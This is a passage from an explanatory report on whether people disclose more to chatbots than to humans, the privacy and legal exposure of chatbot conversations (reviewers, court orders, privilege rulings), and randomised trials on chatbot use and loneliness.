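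But the researchers had divided the sample using another questionnaire that participants filled in themselves. Anyone who was holding back on forms that day would tend to be placed in the milder group and also score low on the anonymous form. A different way of asking would then reveal more symptoms in that group, even if it worked no better in general. This could explain part of the pattern.

The anonymous form removes the threat to a soldier's career, because the answers stay out of the military record. Participants also filled it in alone, on a computer in a private room, so no interviewer was watching them, just as none was when they talked to the virtual human. If anything, the form was more private, because the research team kept video recordings of the interviews. The absence of an observer therefore can't explain why people reported more to the virtual human.

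Lucas and colleagues think people reported more symptoms to the virtual human than on the anonymous form because of rapport, the sense of connection that nods and sympathetic replies can create. But the comparison doesn't rule out simpler explanations. The form required yes-or-no answers, while the virtual human let people talk, and someone who would tick "no" may describe an incident that a researcher counts as a symptom. Everyone also completed the form before the interview, so they had already been thinking about their symptoms when the virtual human asked. To isolate the effect of rapport, researchers would need to compare virtual humans that ask the same open questions with and without the sympathetic behaviour, in random order.

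The US Army and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for both the Ellie experiment and the studies of service members. The military has an interest in soldiers who hide their symptoms, and the researchers were testing a system that their own institute had built. The Royal Society of New Zealand paid for Hsu's work, so it had no such connection.

### What if users learn that someone may read or report what they say?

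If people confide in a machine because no listener is judging them, they should confide less once they learn that company staff may read the conversation or that the system may alert someone. This is an inference from the experiments above, which gave participants neither warning. The closest comparison is the colleague in the next room, but she was listening live and had no power over the participants.

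Gratch and colleagues think people hold back when someone can judge them in the moment. They describe a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes down the answer, which goes into a sealed envelope. People answered more honestly this way, even though they knew somebody would open the envelope later. The participants who thought Ellie was automated were also on video. A notice that staff may someday read a chat might therefore have less effect than a live observer, particularly if the reader is a stranger the user will never meet.

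Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested a related belief, about whether the machine will remember. Their chatbot introduced itself either as a stranger who would forget the conversation or as a companion who would remember it. Participants chatted with it on two days, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies. When loneliness came first, those with the stranger felt more comfortable disclosing. When hobbies came first, the difference in comfort was not significant, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. A lasting record may therefore put people off mainly before they have got used to the listener. Cox and colleagues measured how people felt about disclosing, and their chatbots differed in friendliness as well as memory, so the result is only a rough guide to how a privacy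 notice would affect disclosure.

An alert is a different kind of threat because it can change what happens to the user, so the official military form is a better comparison here than Ellie. In a 2011 study by Warner and colleagues, which Lucas and colleagues describe, soldiers who answered the form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health problems as the official results showed. The effect could therefore be large, although these soldiers had volunteered to answer anonymously and may have differed from the rest, and the small National Guard study found no clear difference between the two forms.

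It would also apply to people who don't mind being judged. The Elon respondent who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist for fear of being hospitalized would have the same reason to hide them from a chatbot that could alert a doctor, even if its replies were kind.

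## Do people tell chatbots more than they tell people?

In experiments, people on average disclose about as much to a machine as to a human who behaves in much the same way. In several experiments they disclosed more to the human, yet people who use chatbots say they have told a chatbot things they kept from a doctor or a friend. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured and which human they compared with the machine.

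*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies of self-disclosure. The review covers chatbots, virtual humans and robots, some secretly operated by a person, and includes only studies in which the machine and the human performed equally well. People disclosed more to machines by 0.025 standard deviations, so the average person talking to a machine disclosed more than about 51% of those talking to a human. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 58%. Weisband and Kiesler's figure of 73%, for computers compared with survey interviewers, is well outside that range.

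Zhou and colleagues also calculated that their data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. However, they had only nine studies, and the results varied somewhat. The variation was not clearly more than chance would produce, so they did not test whether the topic or the kind of partner affected disclosure.

A second meta-analysis, *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), covers 21 studies of health settings. Its abstract, published by Hong Kong Baptist University, does not report an average effect. The meta-analysis mainly examines what leads people to disclose to an AI, rather than whether they would tell a human less.

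### People said more to the researcher

*Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest result in favour of a human listener. In three experiments at the University of Glasgow, each participant talked to a person, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google Nest Mini speaker, in random order. All three asked scripted questions on topics such as money, hobbies, close relationships and looking after one's mental health. The human listener was one of the researchers, who also operated the two machines by remote control, although participants were told that the machines worked by themselves. The table gives the average number of words per answer.

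| Experiment | Participants | To the human | To the robot | To the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 27 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 61 | 127 | 86 | 85 |

The differences were statistically significant in the second and third experiments but not in the first. Participants themselves rated their disclosure to the human higher than to the speaker in all three experiments, and higher than to the robot in two.

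But the longer answers weren't more emotional. A program measured the positive and negative sentiment in each answer, relative to its length, and found no significant difference between the three listeners. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) reexamined the 606 recorded answers for what people had talked about. The themes did not differ significantly either, according to *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025), though the questions had largely determined them.

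Participants had also heard that nobody would normally listen while they talked to the machines. If the absence of a listener were enough to make people open up, the machines should have done better. But most people have little to hide about their hobbies, so they had little to tell a machine that they wouldn't tell a person. The human also had an advantage that the script didn't remove. He stayed silent while people answered, but he nodded and gestured naturally, which a speaker can't do.

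### Less fear, but no more intimacy

In *Digital Confessions* (2024), a study from Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 286 participants talked to either a human or a chatbot, and their conversation partner showed either little empathy or a lot. Participants then rated how intimate their disclosures had been. The ratings were no different for the chatbot than for the human, even though people were less afraid that the chatbot would judge them.

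They also trusted the human more. Only how anonymous people felt directly predicted how intimate their disclosures were. Fear and trust did not, so the results don't support the idea that less fear encouraged people to confide in the chatbot while less trust discouraged them, cancelling each other out.

The finding about fear fits the Ellie experiment, in which people who thought the character was automated were less afraid of being judged. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), whose six studies had 3,341 participants in total, also found that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving support from an AI than from a human. People therefore seem to fear judgement less from a machine fairly consistently, but it is much less certain whether they tell it more.

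People may tell medical chatbots less than they tell doctors. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some imagined being in a room with a doctor, while others saw the conversation as a phone chat with either a doctor or a chatbot. Those who imagined the doctor in the room were the most willing to disclose private information. The average person in that group was more willing than about 72% of those who saw the chatbot.

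Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but this holds only when the human is a doctor seen in person. The difference between the chatbot and a doctor on the phone was small enough to be chance. Many people in the phone group also apparently thought the doctor was a bot. Asked whether they had chatted with a machine, they gave an average answer of 5.1 on a seven-point scale of agreement, compared with 5.9 in the chatbot group. Nobody in the experiment actually disclosed anything. Participants only said whether they would, and someone who has never heard voices can easily say they would tell a doctor about them.

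### Calling a chatbot human

A belief manipulation avoids some of these problems. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used one with the 22 people mentioned earlier. Each person talked to two copies of the same scripted chatbot, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. Both asked about health, work, social life and personal goals.

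People wrote longer answers to Sam than to Chatbot D12 and found the conversation with Sam more comforting, but their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotion, both positive and negative. PsyPost reports that most of them suspected Sam was also a chatbot, so they may have been responding to the name and introduction without believing that Sam was a person. Laban told PsyPost that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude". With 22 participants, even the direction of the effects is uncertain.

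Kleinert had a much larger sample, 492 German university students. They answered increasingly personal questions online, including one about their most treasured memory, and after each answer they read a partner's reply to the same question. No partner was present. Students had written some of the replies earlier in a laboratory, and Google's language model PaLM 2 had written the rest, posing as invented students.

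When the partner was labelled as human, people felt closer to the AI's characters (4.5 on a nine-point scale) than to the real students (3.9). When the partner was labelled as AI, the paper's averages imply about 3.7 for both. The title's claim that AI does better "only when labelled as human" is based on this difference, but the experiment doesn't establish the "only". Even if the label had no effect on the AI's advantage, a difference between the two gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 15 times in 100, so the AI may have kept a smaller advantage when it was labelled as AI.

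The label had a clearer effect on how much people wrote. They wrote 9% more when they thought the partner was human, averaging 198 words compared with 182 when they thought it was an AI. A program also scored self-disclosure by the share of words about oneself, emotions and other people, and the scores were almost identical under the two labels. This measure is crude, because "I love my family" would score very high and the drinker's "nine, most days" would score nothing. Kleinert also excluded anyone who had mental health problems or abused alcohol or drugs, so the drinker couldn't have taken part.

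A chatbot's appearance, like a label, can affect how much people tell it. In an online experiment summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people gave broader and deeper information to a chatbot with a small stylized photo of a woman than to versions with a picture of a robot or a plain circle. In Hsu's experiment, by contrast, participants said more to a sound wave than to a cartoon woman. Hsu had asked about something embarrassing, and a face may discourage people most on such topics, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

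### When the machine talks about itself

People tend to confide in someone who has confided in them. Psychologists call this reciprocity, and it works to some extent with machines. A computer can get users to disclose more by offering information about itself. Youngme Moon described this in *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), a paper about getting consumers to disclose information to computers.

Reciprocity may explain why Kleinert's students felt closer to the AI's characters. PaLM 2's replies to the personal questions scored 38 for self-disclosure, compared with 32 for real students' replies. People who read the AI's replies, believing a human had written them, also disclosed slightly more in their own answers, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The partner's self-disclosure accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's own. If this explanation is right, the AI drew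 people out by disclosing more, and a person who disclosed as much might have done just as well.

Lee (2021), in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, tested reciprocity over three weeks with 47 students at a Japanese university. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger asked all of them about their day and, every other day, asked them some very personal questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them and how they would prefer to die. They could skip any question. One group got only these questions. With the other two groups, the chatbot also made small talk, revealing a little about itself to one group and a lot to the other.

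The students whose chatbot revealed the most about itself wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, and those who had no small talk wrote the shortest. Both small-talk groups also described their feelings in more depth than the group without small talk. The groups differed little in the first week. The gaps widened from about the ninth day, so a single-session experiment would probably have missed them.

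Lee attributes the results to the chatbot's self-disclosure, but the group without it also had no small talk, so ordinary friendliness might have been enough to produce them. Comparing the two groups that had small talk is a fairer test. In that comparison, the chatbot that disclosed more about itself got longer answers to the sensitive questions, but the difference in how deeply people described their feelings was not statistically significant.

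Anything a chatbot reveals about its own life is invented or borrowed from someone else's. PaLM 2 generated its six students and their biographies. Lee told participants that the chatbot was based on a human counsellor's background and experience, but none of it had happened to the chatbot. The stories still created a sense of obligation. One student who had the most revealing version said, "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously." A friend who confides in the drinker takes a risk, which gives him some reason to trust the friend in return, but a chatbot risks nothing by describing a hard year at work.

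### Why the results differ

The table sets out the experiments that compared a machine with a human, or one label with another.

| Study | Machine | Human alternative | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Remote-controlled robot and speaker, with a script | Researcher in the room | Word count | More to the human |
| *Digital Confessions* | Chatbot, probably designed before ChatGPT | A person | Self-rated intimacy | No difference |
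| Alsaad and colleagues | Picture of a chat with a bot | Imagined doctor in the room | Stated willingness | More to the doctor |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Scripted chatbot | The same chatbot, introduced as human | Word count | More to the "human" |
| Kleinert | Replies written in advance by students or PaLM 2, labelled AI | The same replies, labelled human | Word count | Slightly more to the "human" |

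The results that most clearly favour humans are word counts, which measure how much people say, not how intimate it is. When researchers measured something closer to intimacy, they found either no difference, as in the Tilburg ratings and the emotional content of Laban's recordings, or a difference in the machine's favour, as in the stronger emotion people expressed to Chatbot D12. People seem to take more trouble over an answer when they think a person will receive it, but that is different from trusting the person with a secret.

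The topic also matters. In the survey experiments, computers had their largest advantage for behaviour people are ashamed of, and very little advantage for ordinary descriptions of character. Most of the conversations in the table were about things one could discuss with a stranger. *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, a review of AI and mental health stigma, concludes that AI is especially attractive where people expect shame or judgement. Experiments on hobbies and career goals therefore leave out the cases where a machine's advantage should be largest.

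Stigma can't be the whole explanation, because hearing voices is heavily stigmatized and Alsaad's participants still preferred the doctor. A doctor can offer treatment, and people may accept some embarrassment to get it, just as some of the Kenyan trial's participants told the staff about behaviour that qualified them to join. But some of the people with mental health disorders interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* (2026) told language models things they had withheld from professionals, and one found sexual anxiety easier to raise with a model than with a therapist or GP. These interviewees had all chosen to use language models, while Alsaad's participants were a general online sample who may never have wanted to.

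None of the studies in the table used a friend as the human listener. The listener was a stranger or an imagined doctor, or did not exist. A friend knows the drinker's history, which makes a conversation easier to start, but also knows his wife and could tell her. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who said that with a bot there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody." A researcher in Glasgow also poses little risk, since he will probably never meet anyone the participant knows. An experiment with strangers therefore removes one of the main reasons for preferring a machine.

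Anonymity raises a similar problem. It was the only direct predictor of intimacy in *Digital Confessions*, and people in a laboratory are usually about as anonymous to a human listener as to a machine. At home the difference can be large. The drinker's wife knows who he is, while a chatbot company may have his name and email address but isn't part of his life. The experiments may therefore understate how much more people tell chatbots in everyday use. But anonymity doesn't seem to account for everything. One of Lee's students said, "If I'm texting with an anonymous online person, I still cannot disclose everything", because the person would have feelings and might react. Several students were comfortable confiding in the chatbot even though they knew researchers might read their answers.

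The machines were also primitive by the standards of late 2026. Laban's robot and speaker followed a script. Lee's chatbot ran mostly on fixed rules, with some language processing to interpret replies. *Digital Confessions* appeared in 2024, but its chatbot probably predates ChatGPT by years, because Antheunis, Croes and colleagues (2020) presented *Your Secret is Safe with Me*, a paper with nearly the same full title, in February of that year. Warren-Smith's chatbot was scripted too, although the study was published in 2025, and Alsaad's participants only looked at a conversation. Kleinert's experiment is the only one in the table that used a modern kind of language model, PaLM 2, but the model wrote its replies in February 2024, before the participants arrived, so it could not respond to anything they said.

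None of these experiments compared talking freely with a current chatbot to talking with a person. A chatbot that can follow up on "a few drinks" with a sensible question might elicit more than a script does. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* cites work in which people disclosed more to an empathetic language-model agent than to one that stuck to facts. An empathetic human may have the same advantage over a curt one, so people would not necessarily tell better chatbots more than they tell other people.

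### Facts, feelings and secrets

These experiments mostly concern the opening section's claim about emotional depth, and they don't support it as a general rule. The interviews with Ellie are the best evidence for it, but most of the later experiments found no difference in depth.

The claim about facts still rests on the survey research. Hardly any of the chatbot experiments asked for facts about stigmatized behaviour, so they don't show whether the advantage of computer surveys extends to a chatbot that replies.

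The claim that some people tell machines things no person knows holds up best, because an average difference of zero doesn't rule it out. If 100 people each talked to a chatbot and to a person, thirteen might tell the chatbot something they would never tell a person, another thirteen might say less to it by the same amount because they find it pointless to confide in software, and the rest might treat both listeners alike. The average difference would be zero, even though thirteen people had told the chatbot something no person had heard.

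## Why do people confide in a chatbot, and are they right about the risk?

When people explain why they told a chatbot something, they mostly talk about what a person would have done with it. A friend might repeat it, worry about it or bring it up again. People are right that a chatbot is unlikely to do these things. But staff at the company that runs the chatbot can read the conversation in some circumstances, and a court can order someone to hand it over.

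### The reasons people give

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people about companion apps. One Replika user trusted the bot not to gossip and also talked to it to avoid burdening anyone else with problems. Another participant said that people who spread a friend's secrets lose the friend. That is partly an argument for confiding in friends, since the risk of losing the friendship gives them a reason to keep quiet that a chatbot company doesn't have.

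The wish not to be a burden came up even in a study of an exercise app. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) sent 54 people, mostly students, a motivational message every day for four weeks. Participants also wrote a few words each day about how things were going, and some wrote about anxiety or the death of a relative. In later interviews with nine of them, one described sharing things they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about." Another liked being able to "decide what to do with" the advice without having to answer to anyone.

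Participants compared the app to a diary. It replied only once to each entry, so they had time to think, and one began writing in more detail after noticing that it helped them reflect. But people who wrote a lot expected a substantial reply, and one complained of having written a "whole message for like nothing."

Hofer and colleagues conclude that people shared more than they would have with humans because the system was not a person. The study did not compare the system with a human listener, so the conclusion rests on what a few participants said about themselves. Participants had also agreed to take part in research, which suggests they minded a friend's reaction more than the chance that a stranger would read their entries.

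Some people tell a chatbot more than they meant to. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans, almost all of whom said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. They valued being understood, though most did not believe the chatbot felt anything or cared about them. One said the chatbot had identified reasons for their feelings that they hadn't mentioned, which made them more willing to explain what had happened to them. The drinker might ask only why he sleeps badly, get a sensible question about alcohol, and end up telling the chatbot that he has nine drinks most days.

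One participant in Cao and colleagues' study saw the chatbot's lack of feelings as an advantage, because there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Another avoided voice conversations because "people accidentally divulge too much" when they get caught up in them. The study included only people who had already found a chatbot empathic, so it doesn't show how common these views are among all users.

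### Privacy from people and privacy from institutions

Researchers distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns other people, from vertical privacy, which concerns companies and governments. The drinker loses horizontal privacy if his wife finds out about his drinking, and vertical privacy if a reviewer at the company reads his messages or the police obtain them. Chiu and Foote, who take the distinction from a 2019 book by Philipp Masur, count the chatbot as a horizontal partner because users treat it like one. But the company runs the chatbot, so it also receives whatever a user tells the chatbot.

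Chiu and Foote summarize earlier research on social media, which found that people are generally more concerned about horizontal privacy, meaning privacy from other people, than about privacy from companies. Their own interviews mostly fit this. Most users had no strong ongoing concern, although one said the company worried them more than the technology did. Others trusted the company or assumed that their data wasn't important enough to matter. Several worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much.

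Some users gave false names or refused to share photos. One was happy to share any text because "It's not like that can really be traced back to me." In Cao and colleagues' study, most participants took no precautions. A false name may help if hackers steal the company's data, but it does little if the police have the user's phone.

### Who can read a conversation?

A chatbot company can't offer the secrecy of Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that even its operator can't read them. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have to see a question to answer it.

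OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger and send concerning ones to human reviewers, according to *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). If a reviewer finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company reports the user to law enforcement. In one case, it contacted the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty to charges including stalking. Anthropic says it will disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm.

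People at these companies may also read chats for more routine reasons. The table compares the rules for personal accounts in October 2026, according to an OpenAI help page and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Why staff or contractors may read a chat | To investigate abuse or security incidents, help a user, handle legal matters, or improve models unless the user has opted out | To improve services, keep them safe and deal with breaches of the rules |
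| What happens when a user deletes a chat | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already removed the link to the user or must keep the chat for security or legal reasons | Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years |
| Temporary chats | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety | Google keeps them for 72 hours, and reviewers may still see them for safety reasons |

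Both companies advise users not to enter anything sensitive or confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a man who mentions his wife's name and the school where she teaches may still be easy to identify.

Work accounts are less private because the employer manages them. Anthropic offers some administrators tools for viewing chats and files, so if a drinker asks about withdrawal symptoms on his work account, his employer may see the question.

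Waldvogel and De Vynck report that chat logs came up in 12 court cases over two years. The police often get them from the user's phone, with the user's permission. A Missouri student who had damaged 17 cars let officers search his phone, and they found he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". When a teenager sued social media companies, the companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark. A loss of vertical privacy can therefore become a loss of horizontal privacy. The same could happen to the drinker in a divorce, if his wife's lawyer asked for his messages.

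Most users' chats are unlikely to reach the police or a court. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, cites an estimate of more than 800 million weekly users for an unnamed AI platform, evidently ChatGPT. On that estimate, the disclosures would be about one account in ten million. But they don't include phone searches or most civil lawsuits, and the risk is much higher for someone under investigation or fighting for custody of a child.

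Courts can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT queries as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025, *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy*). The users had nothing to do with the case. According to the blog post *Is ChatGPT Confidential*, the order ended that September, but OpenAI still had to give the plaintiffs 20 million randomly selected conversations with identifying details removed.

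### Are chat logs privileged?

Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, was deciding whether prosecutors could read what Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, had written to Claude. Heppner knew he was the target of a fraud investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to use Claude, but he used it to work out a possible defence and later gave them the results. Federal agents found about 31 documents containing these exchanges when they searched his home.

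Rakoff ruled in February that attorney-client privilege, which covers only confidential communications for the purpose of legal advice, did not protect the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this was enough to decide the matter. He also found that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers.

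The confidentiality part of the ruling is the most disputed. In *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026), the law firm Saiber argues that the same logic would remove privilege from email, since email providers have similar policies. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), Curl and Kshirsagar call the ruling flawed and fear that it will make AI less useful to people who need legal help. Even if Rakoff was wrong about confidentiality, Heppner was still not writing to a lawyer.

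Other courts have protected chats under a separate rule, the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. According to Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026), the court reasoned that a litigant gives up this protection by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will see it, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons." Rakoff had denied Heppner the same protection because no lawyer had asked him to prepare the documents.

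Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in June a Texas judge privately read the ChatGPT conversations in a business dispute and ruled that they were protected. The next day, according to the law firm Jones Walker, a New York state judge blocked a demand for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. So the courts disagree about people who use a chatbot to prepare a case. None of these rulings would protect the drinker's message about being scared, because he wasn't preparing for litigation when he wrote it. If he had told a therapist the same thing, the therapist's notes would normally be privileged.

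### Should there be a privilege for conversations with AI?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that conversations with AI need the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, because people increasingly bring it the same kinds of problems. The argument for privilege in those professions is that people won't speak frankly if a court may later hear what they said, and that society benefits when they do. If a drinker needs to be frank with a chatbot to get useful advice, the argument applies to him too.

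The legal scholar Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, objects that every recognized privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship." A lawyer owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. Altman's proposal would give chatbot conversations a lawyer's protection, even though a chatbot can't owe such duties or be disciplined. Lawmakers could impose those duties on the company, but a privilege alone would only keep conversations out of court, and the company's reviewers could still read them.

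Privilege also keeps out evidence that might settle a case, so courts interpret it narrowly. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe another Michigan case, in which a salesman asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. His former employer used the conversation to argue that he had tampered with evidence, and the judge found compelling evidence that he had intentionally held back information. A broad privilege might have hidden that conversation. A narrower one could cover only health and emotional support, but people mix subjects. Courts would have to decide whether a question about drinking before a car accident was a medical matter.

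### Should a chatbot correct the user's mistake?

Some American lawyers advise clients whose freedom or legal liability is at stake not to treat chatbots as trusted confidants, according to a Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). Deciding whether to warn users is harder for a chatbot company, because users may be more open while they are mistaken about the risk.

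It isn't clear how much less people would tell chatbots if they knew the facts about the risk. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study was less willing to share deeply personal details with ChatGPT because someone might read them. But several users in Chiu and Foote's study distrusted the company and kept confiding in its chatbot.

The case for correcting the mistake is that users can't protect themselves from a risk they don't know about. A company can't tell which of its users will be in a custody dispute next year, so it can't warn only them. The company may also be partly responsible for the mistake. A few of Cao and colleagues' participants assumed that a more empathic chatbot would also protect their information better. If a chatbot's sympathetic manner gives users this false belief, and they therefore reveal secrets that the company can use to train its models, the company is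 exploiting their error. Companies do publish warnings, but on help pages rather than in the conversation, where users encounter the sympathy and decide what to type.

The case against a privacy warning is that it can also do harm. Someone who has told nobody else may need the chatbot most, and a privacy notice in reply to "I'm scared I can't stop" could end the conversation. A warning can also mislead, because a user who reads that the police can obtain the chat is unlikely to guess that the police get data from about one account in ten million.

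These are good objections to a badly timed or alarming warning, but not to telling users the truth. Before the first personal conversation, a company could explain that staff may read some chats, that courts can obtain them, and that both are uncommon for most people. It could also explain how to start a temporary chat and, if the service has no feature that alerts relatives, say that the chatbot won't tell anyone the user knows. Some people would still say less, and saying more might have helped a few of them. But a company that stays silent to preserve that benefit is relying on users' mistakes about their own risks, and the users are the ones who would be harmed if their conversations came out.

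Companies could also make the belief more accurate by keeping chats for less time and letting fewer people read them. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study wanted an independent body to confirm that deleted chats were gone. But OpenAI could not have reported the Florida man without scanning his conversations. The company has also faced criticism for reporting too little. It had banned the account of the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without telling the Canadian authorities, and Altman later apologized. As long as companies look for threats like these, users can't have the privacy that some of them imagine.

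## Does it help to tell a machine, and what does telling a person add?

Talking about a worry usually makes people feel better for a while, and it seems to matter little to this short-term relief whether they think a machine or a person is replying. Over several weeks, daily conversations with a chatbot have mostly not made people less lonely, and in the largest trial they made people lonelier. Confiding in a person can help more, because that person can act on what they hear, but it can also do harm if they react badly. Any case for encouraging the drinker to tell somebody depends on this comparison, which researchers have only partly tested.

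### A single conversation

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeffrey Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether it matters who people think they are confiding in. Ho describes the experiment in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with a partner about either a concern and how they felt about it or their schedule for the day. They also chose at random whether to tell each participant that the partner was a person or a chatbot. A person wrote all the replies, because chatbots couldn't yet respond well to somebody's troubles. The two descriptions therefore changed only what participants believed about their partner, like the two stories about Ellie.

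The researchers measured emotional outcomes (such as feeling better), psychological outcomes (such as optimism), and relational outcomes (such as feeling understood and warming to the partner). People who had talked about their feelings did better on all of these than people who had described their schedules. They benefited as much when they thought their partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. They also disclosed as much, which fits the equal ratings of intimacy in *Digital Confessions*.

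But the experiment was too small to establish that the gains were equal. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, it had 98 participants, so about 49 heard each label. With groups that size, the researchers would have missed a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three.

The quality of the reply also matters. The experiment shows that a good reply comforts people who think it came from a machine, but in 2018 machines could rarely write one. They have since improved a great deal. In a 2026 trial at a Canadian university, a chatbot expressed more understanding and care than the students' human partners did, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

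In her dissertation, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions*, Ho (2018) varied both the replies participants got and whether the replies were labeled as coming from a chatbot or a person. Some replies were validating, meaning they treated the participant's feelings as understandable, and others were invalidating. Participants' immediate reactions depended on the kind of reply and not on whether they thought a chatbot had written it, but how much they disclosed and how they fared later did depend on the label. Ho has since written that in some conversations a chatbot may be more distracting than a person and ultimately worse.

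So if the drinker types "I'm scared I can't stop" and gets a kind answer, he will probably feel better that evening. Whether he feels better a month later is a separate question, which researchers have studied with different methods.

### Several weeks of conversation

Four randomised trials have followed people for two to four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied how people used ChatGPT. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared Replika with word games such as Wordle. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned new university students to a chatbot, another student or a journal. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French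 adults to talk to an AI about personal matters every day.

| Trial | People | Length | Groups compared | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and personal or other topics, all with a chatbot | No significant difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika, or word games | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | A chatbot, another student, or a one-sentence journal | Fell only among those texting a student |
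| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | A daily personal conversation with an AI, or carrying on as usual | Rose with the AI |

The French trial deserves the most weight because it is by far the largest and the researchers wrote down their analysis plan in advance. Under that plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the AI group was to have at least one short conversation a day with any AI tool about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns. At the end of the trial, this group reported more loneliness and depression, less satisfaction with life and more dinners alone than the control group. They also spent less time with friends and family in person, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

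The plan's main estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to the AI conversations with everyone assigned to carry on as usual, whether or not they followed the instructions. Including people who ignored them shrinks the difference, so the effect on those who did talk to an AI every day was probably larger.

The effect on loneliness may still have been small. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish the trial, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An effect of that size would make the average person in the AI group lonelier than about 52% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A trial this large can therefore detect a harm that hardly any participant would notice.

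The trial also changed two things at once, because people both talked to a machine and spent part of every day on their own concerns. In the plan, Fréget and colleagues had suggested that the second change might encourage rumination, which is going over the same problem without resolving it. Writing a diary might have had the same effect. They had also suggested that the AI might replace human company. The extra dinners alone seem to fit that explanation better, though someone who already feels lonelier may also stop inviting people. In an interview with Osmonbekov, Fréget guessed that AI conversations sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

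The AI group became lonelier even though they found the conversations pleasant. According to Osmonbekov's article, people thought the conversation went better than it would have with a human. But the researchers' plan lists only a question about how pleasant people find personal conversations with AI, so the trial apparently compared the two groups' opinions of chatbots rather than comparing chatbots with humans.

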